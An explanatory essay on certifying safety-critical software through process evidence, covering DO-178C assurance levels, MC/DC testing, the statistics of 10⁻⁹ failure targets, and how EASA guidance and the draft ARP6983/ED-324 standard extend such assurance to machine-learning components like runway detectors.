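# Process-based assurance for software and AI when the product cannot be fully verified

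## What DO-178C asks for and why testing cannot replace it

Process-based assurance means judging a system's safety partly by how its makers built it. Engineers and regulators rely on it where a failure could kill people and no practical amount of testing could show that failures are rare enough, as with aircraft flight controls or the equipment that shuts down a nuclear reactor. It draws on process evidence, which covers the makers' plans, reviews, records and methods, and who checked the work. Product evidence concerns the finished system and includes tests, measurements, mathematical proofs and operating history. Certifiers normally want both. Rushby (2011) argues in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that all certification comes down to scrutinizing an argument that the evidence justifies certain claims about safety.

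The leading example is DO-178C, the standard for software aboard civil aircraft. RTCA, an American standards organisation, publishes it jointly with its European counterpart EUROCAE, whose edition is numbered ED-12C. The first version came out in 1982, and a complete rewrite, DO-178B, in 1992. DO-178C appeared in December 2011 after more than six years of committee work. It updates the 1992 text without replacing it, so most of what researchers learned about DO-178B still applies. Developers don't have to use the standard, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as one way to get software approved. The European Union's regulator, EASA, also lists it as an acceptable means of compliance in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, which says that an applicant who chooses it should satisfy every objective for the software's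 level.

People now debate how far this kind of evidence can reach because of a newer type of program, the learned model. Its behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to data rather than from rules that a person wrote. Examples include large language models and image recognisers that find runways in camera pictures. The developers of such a recogniser choose the data, the training method and the tests, but they do not write the rules it uses to tell a runway from a road. Some engineers and regulators think that standards like DO-178C can be applied to the data, training and evaluation of learned models. Others think a well-documented process is weak evidence of what an opaque model will do, and still others would use it to support one part of a larger argument.

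### From hazard to objective

The FAA certifies whole aircraft and engines rather than software by itself, because regulators have learned from experience that many hazards come from unforeseen interactions between systems that seemed separate. Engineers therefore start by listing the aircraft's functions and asking what would happen if each one failed. A function can fail by doing nothing, doing the wrong thing, or doing something nobody intended, and doing nothing is often the least harmful of these. Rushby gives the example of fire in the cargo hold. Designers can reduce that hazard with a system that detects and suppresses fires automatically, but then they have to ask how reliable the new system is and what new hazards it creates.

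A safety assessment separate from DO-178C grades each possible failure by its worst effect. The scale in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) runs from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic", which means multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The grade determines the assurance level of any software that could cause the failure, from A, the strictest, to E. If the assessors assign Level D to software whose failure could bring down the aircraft, the developers can follow DO-178C perfectly and still leave in a fatal mistake.

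The level determines how many objectives the developer must satisfy. Each objective is something the developer must show, such as that every requirement has been tested.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable frequency per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178B | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | about 10⁻⁹ or less | 66 | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, death or serious injury of a few people | about 10⁻⁷ or less | 65 | 69 |
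| C | Major: significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less | 57 | 62 |
| D | Minor: slight loss of safety margin | about 10⁻³ or less | 28 | 26 |
| E | None | no limit | 0 | 0 |

Sources disagree on the Level C figure in the last column. Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit* counts 63 objectives, while *DO-178C Guidance*, by Rapita Systems, a company that sells verification tools, gives 62. The smaller number looks right. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a study by NASA researchers for the FAA, describes seven objectives as new at Level B: three on compatibility with the computer that will run the software, three on whether the design and code can be verified, and one on test coverage. Subtracting those seven from Level B's 69 objectives leaves 62 for Level C.

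The requirements grow most between Level D and Level C. At Level D, a developer mainly has to write down what the software should do and show that the finished program does it. From Level C upwards, the standard also covers the detailed design and the source code. Level A adds only two objectives to those of Level B, both about testing and code coverage.

The higher levels differ more in who does the checking. For some objectives the standard requires independence, meaning somebody outside the development team must do the verification. Holloway and Graydon list thirteen objectives that gain this requirement at Level B, including the checks that the software requirements agree with the system requirements and that the source code agrees with the detailed design. Level A extends the requirement to more objectives.

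### One requirement on its way to the aircraft

This example uses the cargo fire system, with some invented details. Suppose the safety assessment has put the software at Level A, and the aircraft's designers give the software team this system requirement: if there is fire in the hold, release the extinguishing gas.

The team begins by turning this into a high-level requirement, which states what the software must do but not how. It might read, "When the system is armed and either the smoke detector or the heat detector reports fire, open the gas valve." Several objectives apply to this requirement. Reviewers must show that it complies with the system requirement, that it is accurate, consistent and verifiable, and that it suits the target computer. They must also show a documented link from it to the system requirement. Engineers use the term traceability for such links, which run in both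 directions between each requirement and its design, code and tests.

Software teams often need to specify behavior that no system requirement mentions. Here they might decide that a detector must report fire for half a second before the signal counts, so that electrical noise cannot release the gas. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement, and the team has to send it back to the people who run the safety assessment, who may know why half a second matters.

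Developers next define the software architecture and write low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to work from, and reviewers compare both with the high-level requirements. The programmer then writes the source code, which for this decision might be the single line "if armed and (smoke or heat), open the valve", and reviewers compare it with the low-level requirements. A compiler translates the source code into executable code, the instructions that the aircraft's computer will run. The executable code must comply with both the high-level and the low-level requirements and cope with abnormal conditions. Testers check this with cases derived from the requirements, using both ordinary inputs and abnormal ones, such as a detector value outside its range.

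Several other objectives concern the checking itself. The developer must show that the tests cover every requirement and must measure how much of the code the tests exercised. Configuration management requires a label on every version of every document and program, a procedure for reporting problems, and an archive from which the developer could rebuild any past release. The other evidence depends on configuration management, because a test report is of little use if nobody can establish which version of the fire software the testers ran.

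In the United States, engineers who work for the manufacturers but have FAA approval do much of the oversight. They review the work at set stages during development.

### MC/DC, and what one objective can do

The coverage objectives are the clearest example of how DO-178C combines product inspection with process discipline. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement at least once. At Level B, they must also make every decision, such as the one that opens the gas valve, come out both true and false. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

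The valve decision is "A and (B or C)", where A means armed, B means smoke and C means heat. The three true-or-false conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC.

| Test | A: armed | B: smoke | C: heat | Valve opens? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | true | false | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | true | yes |
| 4 | false | true | false | no |

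Tests 1 and 4 differ only in A and have different outcomes, so changing A alone can change the outcome. Tests 1 and 2 show the same for B, and tests 2 and 3 for C.

The Level B rule is much easier to satisfy. Tests 1 and 4 would be enough, since the valve opens in one and stays shut in the other. But a program that ignored both detectors and released the gas whenever the system was armed would also pass both. If all four tests were run, that program would fail test 2. A program that left out the heat detector would fail test 3, and one with "and" typed in place of "or" would fail tests 1 and 3.

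MC/DC can still miss errors. If the programmer wrote an exclusive "or", the valve would open only if exactly one detector reported fire. That program would pass all four tests, with full MC/DC, but do nothing when smoke and heat occurred together, as they probably would in a real fire. A sensible tester working from the requirement would try that case anyway, but MC/DC alone does not require it.

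Aviation accepts the gap because exhaustive testing quickly becomes impractical. A decision with n separate inputs needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC but 2ⁿ to cover every combination. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) reports a count of the logical expressions in five Level A units from two aircraft models. About four in five had a single condition, and two had 36 or more. With 36 inputs, MC/DC might need only 37 tests, while covering every combination would take nearly 69 billion, or almost 22 years at a hundred tests a second.

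This objective gets most of its value from a rule that testers must write the tests from the requirements, without consulting the code, and only then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. Rushby finds three purposes in this rule. The most obvious is to test the executable code thoroughly. Another is to force developers to write detailed requirements, since tests written from vague ones will never reach every branch of the code. If the fire system's only requirement were "respond to fire", no tester would think to vary the heat detector's input while holding the smoke detector's constant. The third purpose is to expose unreachable code. If a programmer left in a shortcut that opens the valve during maintenance, and no requirement mentions it, no test derived from the requirements will exercise it, and the coverage measurement will show a gap. Hayhurst and colleagues warn against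 closing such a gap with a test written from the code, because the tester would then be treating whatever the code does as correct. The developer has to find out why the gap exists, and may then need to add a missing requirement or remove the code.

DO-178B did not state any of these purposes. Rushby saw a practical danger in this omission, because the standard lets a developer propose another method that meets the intent of an objective. A developer could propose a technique that tests the code just as thoroughly, without anyone noticing that it no longer pushes developers to write detailed requirements or look for stray code.

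### How much of this is process

Many of DO-178C's objectives concern the product, so the common description of it as a process standard is only partly accurate. In a preliminary analysis, Holloway sorted the 71 Level A objectives by the role each would play in an argument that the software is fit to fly. He put 21 in the main argument, that the software is correct. One of these is that the executable code complies with the high-level requirements, and if it doesn't, the software is wrong. Another 36 affect how much confidence the main argument deserves. Some of these concern only process, such as whether the plans follow the standard and whether a procedure exists for reporting problems. Another, statement coverage, concerns the tests and the code. A program can be correct even if its tests missed some statements, but there is less reason to believe it is. The other 14 objectives set the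 context, for instance by defining what activities will take place.

DO-178C fixes the objectives but does not prescribe in much detail how to meet them. It describes activities for each stage, but a developer may substitute others if the certifying authority agrees.

None of them measures safety. The fire software could meet every one of its requirements and still be dangerous, if those requirements had it release the gas while somebody was working in the hold. Holloway and Graydon write that a developer who follows DO-178C with bad requirements may well implement them correctly. Correctness can substitute for safety under the standard only because of the assumption that the right requirements have come from a competent safety assessment, which will also cover any derived ones. Holloway and Graydon add that DO-178C alone would serve a software team badly if the team was used to writing its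 own requirements.

The objectives do not measure correctness directly either. Tests cover only a sample of the possible inputs, and a review is only as good as the reviewer. The developer ends up with a large body of evidence that mistakes had many chances to be found. Nobody has worked out how strong that evidence is. Holloway and Graydon tried to reconstruct how each group of objectives supports its conclusion, and repeatedly found no reason given in DO-178C or its companion documents. The committee behind the standard had tried to write a rationale. Its members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but agreed much less on why, and least of all on why a given objective should apply at one level and not at another.

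### The 10⁻⁹ target

All this effort is justified because the permitted failure rate is too low to confirm by running the software and counting failures. US rules say that a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA describes as not expected to occur in the total operational life of all aircraft of one type. Where engineers need a figure, it is an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour, or one in a billion. The FAA treats this figure as a guideline, and a calculation that meets it is not sufficient on its own. The rules also forbid any single failure from leading to catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

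Rushby gives a simple derivation of the 10⁻⁹ figure. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10⁷ hours in all. Suppose each aircraft has ten systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways. If none of those hundred failures is to occur in 10⁷ hours, each must have a rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Accident records lead to the same figure. Before aircraft relied heavily on software, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. That makes 10⁻⁷ per hour, which gives 10⁻⁹ when divided among a hundred possible failures. The inputs are out of date, since successful aircraft types now sell in the thousands and fly more hours, but the figure is still used.

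Software can have a failure rate even though it does not wear out and a program that mishandles a certain input will mishandle it every time. Nobody knows when weather, pilots and sensors will next produce an input that triggers a hidden fault, so the failures look random. Statisticians can therefore treat them much as they treat hardware failures.

They can also work out how long a test would take. In Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the example is a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the mean time to failure is

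10 hours ÷ −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours.

If n copies run side by side and each one that fails is replaced, the expected time until r failures have occurred is the mean time to failure multiplied by r and divided by n. In Butler and Finelli's example, the expected time to a single failure is about 1.14 million years with one copy, 114,000 years with ten, and 114 years with ten thousand. A reliable estimate needs far more than one failure, so it would take even longer. Butler and Finelli thought the cost of the equipment would rarely allow more than ten copies. Their example allows a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is ten times stricter than the FAA's figure. Under the FAA's figure, ten copies would take about 11,400 years to produce one failure.

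A developer can also test a program's reliability by running it long enough without a failure. If a program fails with probability p on each demand, the chance that it survives n demands is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 1 percent when n is about 4.6 divided by p. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) accordingly gives 4,600 demands without failure for 99 percent confidence that p is below 10⁻³, and ten times as many for each further power of ten. For continuous operation, the same arithmetic requires 4.6 billion hours without a failure to show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour. A thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would take about 1,500 years to complete those hours.

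Even those hours count as evidence only if somebody detects every failure and the inputs during the test have exactly the same distribution as the inputs in later use. To show why the match must be exact, Ladkin and Littlewood describe software with a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its critical job. A rare combination of inputs switches this mode on. If that combination never occurred in the recorded history but occurs now and then in a new installation, millions of failure-free hours don't predict how reliable the software will be there. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so Littlewood (2000) argues in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the cautious course is to treat the repaired program as new and start counting again from zero.

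One proposed way around this arithmetic is to record how a program improves as its developers remove faults, fit a curve and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data from six programs. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as six faults were found. A flight control system that takes ten inputs a second would need a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the curve held to that level, the developers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would take some 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The times are so long because frequent faults are found early and rare ones remain. Littlewood cites records from large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

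Speeding up the tests helps only if the system spends most of its time waiting for input. A system that receives one input a month and processes it in a tenth of a second could reach the target after 16 days of testing, but a flight control system already runs at close to the full speed of its computer. Experiments have shown that versions of a program written by separate teams do not fail independently, partly because different teams make similar mistakes and partly because some inputs are hard for everybody. Letting the versions vote therefore improves reliability much less than it would if their failures were independent. Mathematical proof avoids statistics, but it establishes only that a program matches its specification, which may be wrong.

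### From correctness to failure rates

DO-178B states that it sets no numerical targets for software errors because no available method gave trustworthy results. The aircraft-level rules tolerate different rates for different classes of failure, 10⁻⁹ per hour for one and 10⁻⁷ for another. But the software objectives are all about correctness, and the higher levels just have more of them. Rushby calls this a conundrum, because it is unclear why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower rate of failure.

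The answer he favours goes back to work by Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood in the late 1990s. It relies on the idea of a perfect program, one with no fault that could ever cause a safety failure, however long it runs. Perfection is judged against what the requirements should have been, so a program that correctly implements its written requirements may still be imperfect. Few people would swear that a given Level A program is perfect, but many would accept that it might be, and that it is more likely to be perfect than a program built only to Level B. A program's possible perfection is the probability that it is perfect. This probability is a judgement rather than a measured frequency, because a particular program either has such a fault or does not.

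For a system that acts on demand, the rest is elementary probability. The chance of failure on a randomly chosen demand splits into two cases:

P(fails) = P(fails if perfect) × P(perfect) + P(fails if imperfect) × P(imperfect)

A perfect program never fails, so the first product is zero. What remains gives the bound

P(fails) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(fails if imperfect)

The formula uses "at most" because an assessor has only cautious upper estimates of the two quantities on the right. Rushby acknowledges that this account is simplified. A full treatment has to justify estimating the two quantities separately and handle failure rates per hour as well as failures per demand. But the formula shows what each kind of evidence is for. Careful development makes it less likely that the software has a dangerous fault, and testing puts an upper limit on how often the software could fail if it has one.

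Regulators in different industries rely almost entirely on one or the other of these two probabilities. In nuclear protection, where software shuts down a reactor when something goes wrong, they assume that the software is imperfect. P(imperfect) is then 1, the developer gets no credit for a good process, and testing alone has to show that the software meets its target. This is feasible because the target is modest. For the main protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, the requirement was at most one failure per thousand demands, which 4,600 successful demands would support with 99 percent confidence. After licensing, engineers there ran a test of about 46,000 demands, enough to support one failure per ten thousand. Rushby points out that giving the process some credit would reduce the testing needed. If regulators accepted that decent development practice leaves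 at most a one-in-ten chance of imperfection, testing would only have to show that an imperfect program fails less than once in a hundred demands, because the product of the two numbers is still one in a thousand. By Ladkin and Littlewood's table, that would take 460 demands.

Littlewood used the same reasoning for a pair of systems. Sizewell B backs up its main protection system, which has about 100,000 lines of code, with a much simpler hard-wired one. Suppose the complex system fails once in 10,000 demands and the simple one has a 1-in-100 chance of being imperfect. If these are independent, the pair fails at most once in a million demands, which direct testing could not have shown in practice. Independence is easier to accept here than for the voting programs. Two imperfect systems may well fail on the same difficult input, but whether the backup contains a fault at all does not depend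 on which demand arrives.

Aircraft certification reverses the nuclear regulators' approach by assuming that imperfect software will fail, which sets P(fails if imperfect) to 1. Developers test their software heavily, as the objectives require, and the finished aircraft flies many hours of trials, but they claim no failure rate from either. Meeting the Level A target therefore depends entirely on P(imperfect), the chance that the software contains even one dangerous fault, which would have to be about one in a billion. Rushby himself doubts that DO-178B provides that level of assurance.

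The demand looks less extreme beside the FAA's verbal definition. A perfect program never fails, so the chance that a program is imperfect limits the chance that it will fail at any time in the life of a fleet, not just in one hour. If the software behind each of the hundred catastrophic failures in Rushby's derivation has a one-in-10,000 chance of being imperfect, the chance that any of them ever occurs through a software fault is at most 1 percent. Many people would call that "not anticipated". Engineers could also discuss such a claim without embarrassment, which is hard to say of a claim of one in a billion.

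For aircraft software, either number comes from expert judgement of the evidence that DO-178C generates. Littlewood was not convinced that this judgement was well founded. He accepted that extremely reliable software requires good practice, but he saw no evidence that good practice is enough. Hardly anyone had published figures on how reliable the software from a given process turned out to be in service. Even if such figures existed, they would describe the average program from that process, while the certifier has to decide about a specific program.

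## The case for extending process standards to machine learning

Engineers who want standards like DO-178C for learned models argue that a disciplined process finds mistakes before they reach the aircraft, and that mistakes in a learned model, like those in an ordinary program, enter at steps people can name and check. For example, engineers might collect pictures from too few airports, label a taxiway as a runway, include a test picture in the training data, or introduce rounding errors when they convert the finished model for a smaller computer. If a standard sets an objective for each of these steps, reviewers can look for the mistake where it would occur. Most of the engineers who make this argument don't promise a rate of one failure in a billion hours, and nobody can show that DO-178C achieves that rate either.

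Supporters of this approach concede that parts of DO-178C don't work for machine learning. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at two helicopter makers and an avionics company, point out that nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights in a neural network. Measuring coverage is also uninformative, because every input exercises all the network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 percent. Coverage would have exposed the forgotten maintenance shortcut in the cargo fire software, but it can't expose parts of a neural network that serve no requirement.

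But the weights are the only part that reviewers cannot read. They can inspect the requirements, the pictures, the labels and the test results. The code that runs the finished model on the aircraft is ordinary software, so DO-178C still applies to it. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that a learned model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and the learning process behind it. On this view, the training data is something like the source code of a conventional program, and a certifier can learn more about the product by reviewing the data than the phrase "process evidence" suggests.

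### Learning assurance

EASA set out the most detailed public version of this approach in a concept paper of March 2024. Its central term, learning assurance, means planned and systematic actions that justify confidence that the developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. These actions must also justify confidence that the resulting component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalises to new inputs, and stays robust in adverse conditions. The definition therefore covers evidence about the product as well as the process.

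Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left arm runs down from requirements through design to code, and the right arm runs up through the tests. EASA adds a second V beside the first to make a W. On the first downstroke, the developers set the component's requirements, prepare the data and plan the training. They train the model at the bottom and verify it on the way up. On the second downstroke, they convert the trained model into a form that the aircraft's computer can run. On the last upstroke, they verify the converted model, confirm that the earlier checks on data and learning were complete, and test the whole component against its requirements. They repeat parts of this process many times, because a poor test result may mean they need more data.

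Much of the supporting process comes from conventional practice. The developers must put the data sets, and the tools that transformed them, under configuration management, so that someone can later trace each model to the pictures that produced it. They must also report derived requirements to the safety assessors. For example, if the data team for a runway detector discards every picture in which the runway is less than 20 pixels wide, it has in effect decided that the detector need not work at long range, when the safety assessors may have assumed that it would.

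### A runway detector, step by step

One of EASA's worked cases is a landing aid from the company Daedalean for small aircraft flying in daylight and clear weather. A neural network finds the runway in images from a forward-facing camera, and conventional software tracks the runway and calculates how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path. The table follows such a detector through the W-shaped process. The steps are EASA's, but the errors are invented examples.

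| Step | Record it leaves | Error it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Define the operating conditions | Ranges for light, distance, approach angle, runway surface and camera blur | Nobody decided what should happen when the sun is low behind the runway |
| Collect pictures | The origin of each picture, including camera, airport and date | The pictures come from a different camera from the one on the aircraft |
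| Label them | Labelling instructions and the results of reviews | Some labellers counted the paved overrun as runway |
| Prepare them | Every transformation, in a form that others can repeat | Cropping cut off runways near the edge of the picture |
| Split them into sets | A list showing which picture went where | Pictures from the same landing are in both the training and test sets |
| Train | The network's design, its settings, the target scores and the training curves | The network is memorising its training pictures |
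| Verify the trained model | Test scores, including results with noise, fog and snow | Slight haze makes the detector lose the runway |
| Convert and install it | Each change to the model, and a comparison of outputs before and after | Rounding shifts the runway's edge by several pixels |
| Check the checks | An analysis of which conditions the tests covered | No test combined a wet runway with long range |

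The first row defines the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work. Everything later depends on this definition, because the developers judge whether their data is sufficient by comparing it with these conditions.

Completeness means that the data covers the whole domain. One method EASA suggests is to divide each parameter into bands, treat every combination of bands as a box, and count the pictures in each box. Five parameters of ten bands each make 100,000 boxes, and a sixth would make a million. For the final check on test coverage, EASA proposes covering the combinations of bands for each pair of parameters instead. Five parameters make ten pairs with 100 combinations each, or 1,000 in all, and each picture covers ten of them. Like MC/DC, this check doesn't require testing every combination, and it has a similar weakness. It could miss a detector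 failure that occurs only when the runway is wet, the sun is low and the camera is vibrating.

A data set can have something in every box and still be unrepresentative, for example because it contains far too many pictures of sunny afternoons. For simple quantities such as altitude or brightness, statisticians have standard tests of whether the data follows the distribution expected in service. Pictures are harder to assess, because counting boxes can find gaps only along dimensions that somebody has specified, and EASA acknowledges that nobody can list all the backgrounds against which a runway might appear. It says that assessing completeness takes a mixture of methods and a lot of expert judgement in each case.

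Splitting the data into sets guards against a detector that has only memorised its examples. Developers fit the weights to a training set, choose between candidate models with a validation set, and keep a test set for the end. For safety-related uses, EASA says the test set should have no data point in common with the other two. Developers could follow this rule literally and still make the error in the table. A camera taking 20 pictures a second records hundreds of nearly identical views on a single approach, and each counts as a different data point. If these views are divided between the training and test sets, a detector could score well by recognising the airport. The developer needs a stricter rule, such as keeping every picture from certain airports out of training, and the reviewer has to know enough to ask for it.

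EASA also warns that if the detector fails its test and the developers go back to improve the data or the training, they may need a new independent test set, because the old one has now influenced the design. Littlewood gave similar advice about repaired programs.

### The generalisation objective

EASA also tells developers to give a numerical bound on generalisation, and this is the most mathematically ambitious of its objectives. The quantity to bound is the generalisation gap G, the difference between a model's error rate on its training data and its error rate in operation. The developer picks a tolerance ε and a small probability δ, and has to show that

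P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

where the probability is taken over the training sets that the developers might have drawn. A classic result from statistical learning theory gives such a bound from only two facts, the number of training examples N and the model family's VC dimension d, a measure of how many different patterns the family can fit:

G < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

A formula like this, which derives a limit on errors in operation from facts about development, is close to what supporters of process standards need, but for neural networks the limit is very loose. Suppose d is a million, which is modest for a modern network, and the developers have a million pictures. With δ at 1 percent, the formula only limits the gap between the error rates in training and in operation to 83 percentage points. Lowering that limit to one percentage point would take about 124 billion pictures. EASA acknowledges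 that such bounds are often too loose for large models without an unreasonable amount of training data, though it hopes for sharper ones.

In the meantime it allows a much more practical bound, which comes from the test set and ignores the model's complexity. By a standard inequality, 100,000 independent test pictures are enough to say with 99 percent confidence that the true error rate is at most half a percentage point above the measured one. But the developer is then relying on product evidence again, and the process supports that evidence by giving reasons to believe that the test pictures were independent and resembled those the aircraft will meet. Half a percentage point per picture is also far from an aircraft-level target stated in failures per flight hour.

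### From the trained model to the deployed one

The last part of the W suits the traditional approach best. Developers train a network on powerful computers and then convert it for the small, certified computer on the aircraft. They remove the parts needed only for training, change the file format and may switch to simpler arithmetic. Each change has a definite correct result, because the converted model should behave like the original within a tolerance set in advance. EASA tells developers to record every conversion, run the same test set through both versions and explain any difference. If developers alter the model's behaviour on purpose, as when they remove some of the weights to save memory, the change belongs to the learning phase and they must verify the model again.

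These checks could catch serious mistakes, and nobody has to understand the network to carry them out. The same is true of many of the data checks, such as looking for a mislabelled runway or a missing camera. The approach helps much less when every step went well but the model still learned a rule that nobody intended. EASA allows for this in a separate part of its guidance, which deals with the risk that remains when developers cannot open the "black box" far enough to satisfy all the objectives.

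Many teams adapt a network that someone else has trained. EASA lets them use the supplier's documentation to satisfy several of the learning objectives, but if the documentation is inadequate, they have to satisfy those objectives themselves. If the network was trained on pictures of uncertain origin, they could have to start again.

### The joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324

EASA's concept paper is guidance from one regulator, but an international committee has been working since 2019 on a counterpart to DO-178C for machine learning. EUROCAE and SAE International, an American engineering society, run the committee together, and its document is numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324. The work required more than revising existing texts. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev et al., 2022) compared existing standards and guidelines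 with the committee's draft list of learning assurance objectives and found that only three covered more than half of the list.

The draft has the same W shape as EASA's guidance and also uses the term learning assurance. It adds a layer between the existing standards for whole aircraft and those for conventional software and hardware, which it leaves unchanged. In this layer, engineers assure each machine learning constituent as a single unit. A constituent is one or more models together with the data processing they need to run. For the runway detector, it would include the network and the software that crops and scales the pictures. Engineers use conventional safety assessment to determine what the constituent must do and how severe its failure would be. The new standard covers its data, training and verification, and DO-178C applies when programmers write the code that runs it.

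According to presentation slides from SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first release covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. It excludes information security and human factors. It also stops at Level C, so developers cannot use it for functions that the safety assessment puts at Level A or B, the two highest levels. The committee presents this limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the committee's members, who include the regulators, have not agreed on what to require at Levels A and B.

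EASA's concept paper sets the same limit for supervised learning, because there are no accepted methods yet for meeting some of the hardest objectives at Levels A and B. For unsupervised learning, where the examples have no labels, it initially allows only Level D. It also forbids designers to lower the level of any item inside the machine learning component, even if the rest of the system would contain a failure.

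The ceiling matters to the argument because process evidence is hardest to replace at Level A, where testing cannot confirm the target. At Level C, by Ladkin and Littlewood's arithmetic, 460,000 hours without a failure would be enough, provided every failure is detected. A fleet of a thousand aircraft could fly those hours in about eight weeks, though a developer could not fly nearly that many before certification. Errors in the process would show up fairly soon in service, and they shouldn't bring down an aircraft. The first release therefore covers the uses that depend least on process evidence, which is a sensible place to begin but gives little support to claims about the highest levels.

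A small precedent already exists for low-criticality software. Collins Aerospace replaced a slow conventional algorithm for suggesting an economical cruising altitude with a compact neural network. The pilot can ignore the advice, so the function is at Level D. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operational design domain, and its training data and procedure, along with test results showing that the model met its requirements. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this kind of evidence could satisfy the existing rules. An applicant and a regulator can apparently reach such an agreement, at least when the network replaces a known algorithm whose answers can be used to check it.

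The committee has taken longer than it hoped. A first SAE ballot, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE released a draft for wider consultation that August. EUROCAE was then aiming to publish by the end of 2025, though the slides from the same summer give June 2026. In its *Annual Report 2025*, EUROCAE moved the date to the third quarter of 2026. In late October 2026, its *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A second issue is to cover further techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The FAA has objected that the draft concentrates on development at the expense of the finished model.

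### Europe's proposed rules

On 10 November 2025, without waiting for the standard, EASA published a proposal (NPA 2025-07) that would turn much of its guidance into formal specifications. EASA presents it as aviation's response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act, and expects it to maintain the current level of safety. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that use supervised or unsupervised learning and that assist people or work alongside them. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes it as the first of two proposals, the second of which will apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation.

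Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had yet to publish its responses. The proposal refers to the draft of ED-324, so the delay to the standard also affects the regulator. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA had worried about whether the standard would be ready in time to support its rules.

In June 2026 the agency also released a draft third issue of its concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) says the draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and facts. It also explores advanced automation, where the human supervisor may be elsewhere or absent. Supporters can cite this as evidence that the framework is adaptable, but its scope is growing faster than the experience behind it. EASA set the ceiling at Level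 C because it had little operational experience with the guidance for supervised learning.

### The same steps in other industries

Work outside aviation also divides the problem this way. In 2021, researchers at the University of York published a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems). Its six stages cover the scope of the assurance work, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers produce evidence and also write down the argument that connects it to a safety claim, a step DO-178C does not require. The result is part of a safety case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

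In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, which adapts two earlier automotive standards to AI. One covers faults in a car's electronics, and the other covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as a working camera system mistaking a white lorry for the sky. ISO/PAS 8800 has its own life cycle for data and, like AMLAS, calls for an assurance argument.

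All three documents cover requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. They differ more in what developers should hand over than in where to check for errors. The committee behind ED-324 drew on AMLAS, so the documents are not three independent pieces of evidence for the approach, but their overlap does suggest that engineers who study the problem keep finding the same places to check.

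### Regulating management

*Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025), by the law professor Cary Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum, argues more broadly that governments should regulate AI by regulating how firms manage its risks. Guardrails are fixed in place, and AI systems are too varied and change too quickly for anybody to know in advance where to put them. Coglianese and Crum therefore prefer a leash, which allows movement but keeps someone in control. In practice, the law would require each firm to identify the risks of its own systems, plan how to control them, monitor the results and keep records that a regulator can examine.

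The reasoning goes back to Coglianese and David Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), which compares three kinds of rule. A regulator can prescribe a technology, such as a particular filter on a chimney. It can set a limit on the outcome and leave the method to the firm. Or it can require the firm to do its own planning, which is called management-based regulation. Prescribing a technology works if firms are alike and the regulator knows what they should do. Limits on outcomes work if the regulator can measure them. Management-based rules are for cases where neither condition holds, such as food safety, because kitchens and factories differ and inspectors cannot test every meal.

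Safety-critical machine learning fits that description well. Developers know far more about their models than any government does, and the failures that matter most are too rare to measure beforehand. Standards such as DO-178C and ED-324 are somewhat more prescriptive because they set objectives for the developer, but they too leave the method largely open.

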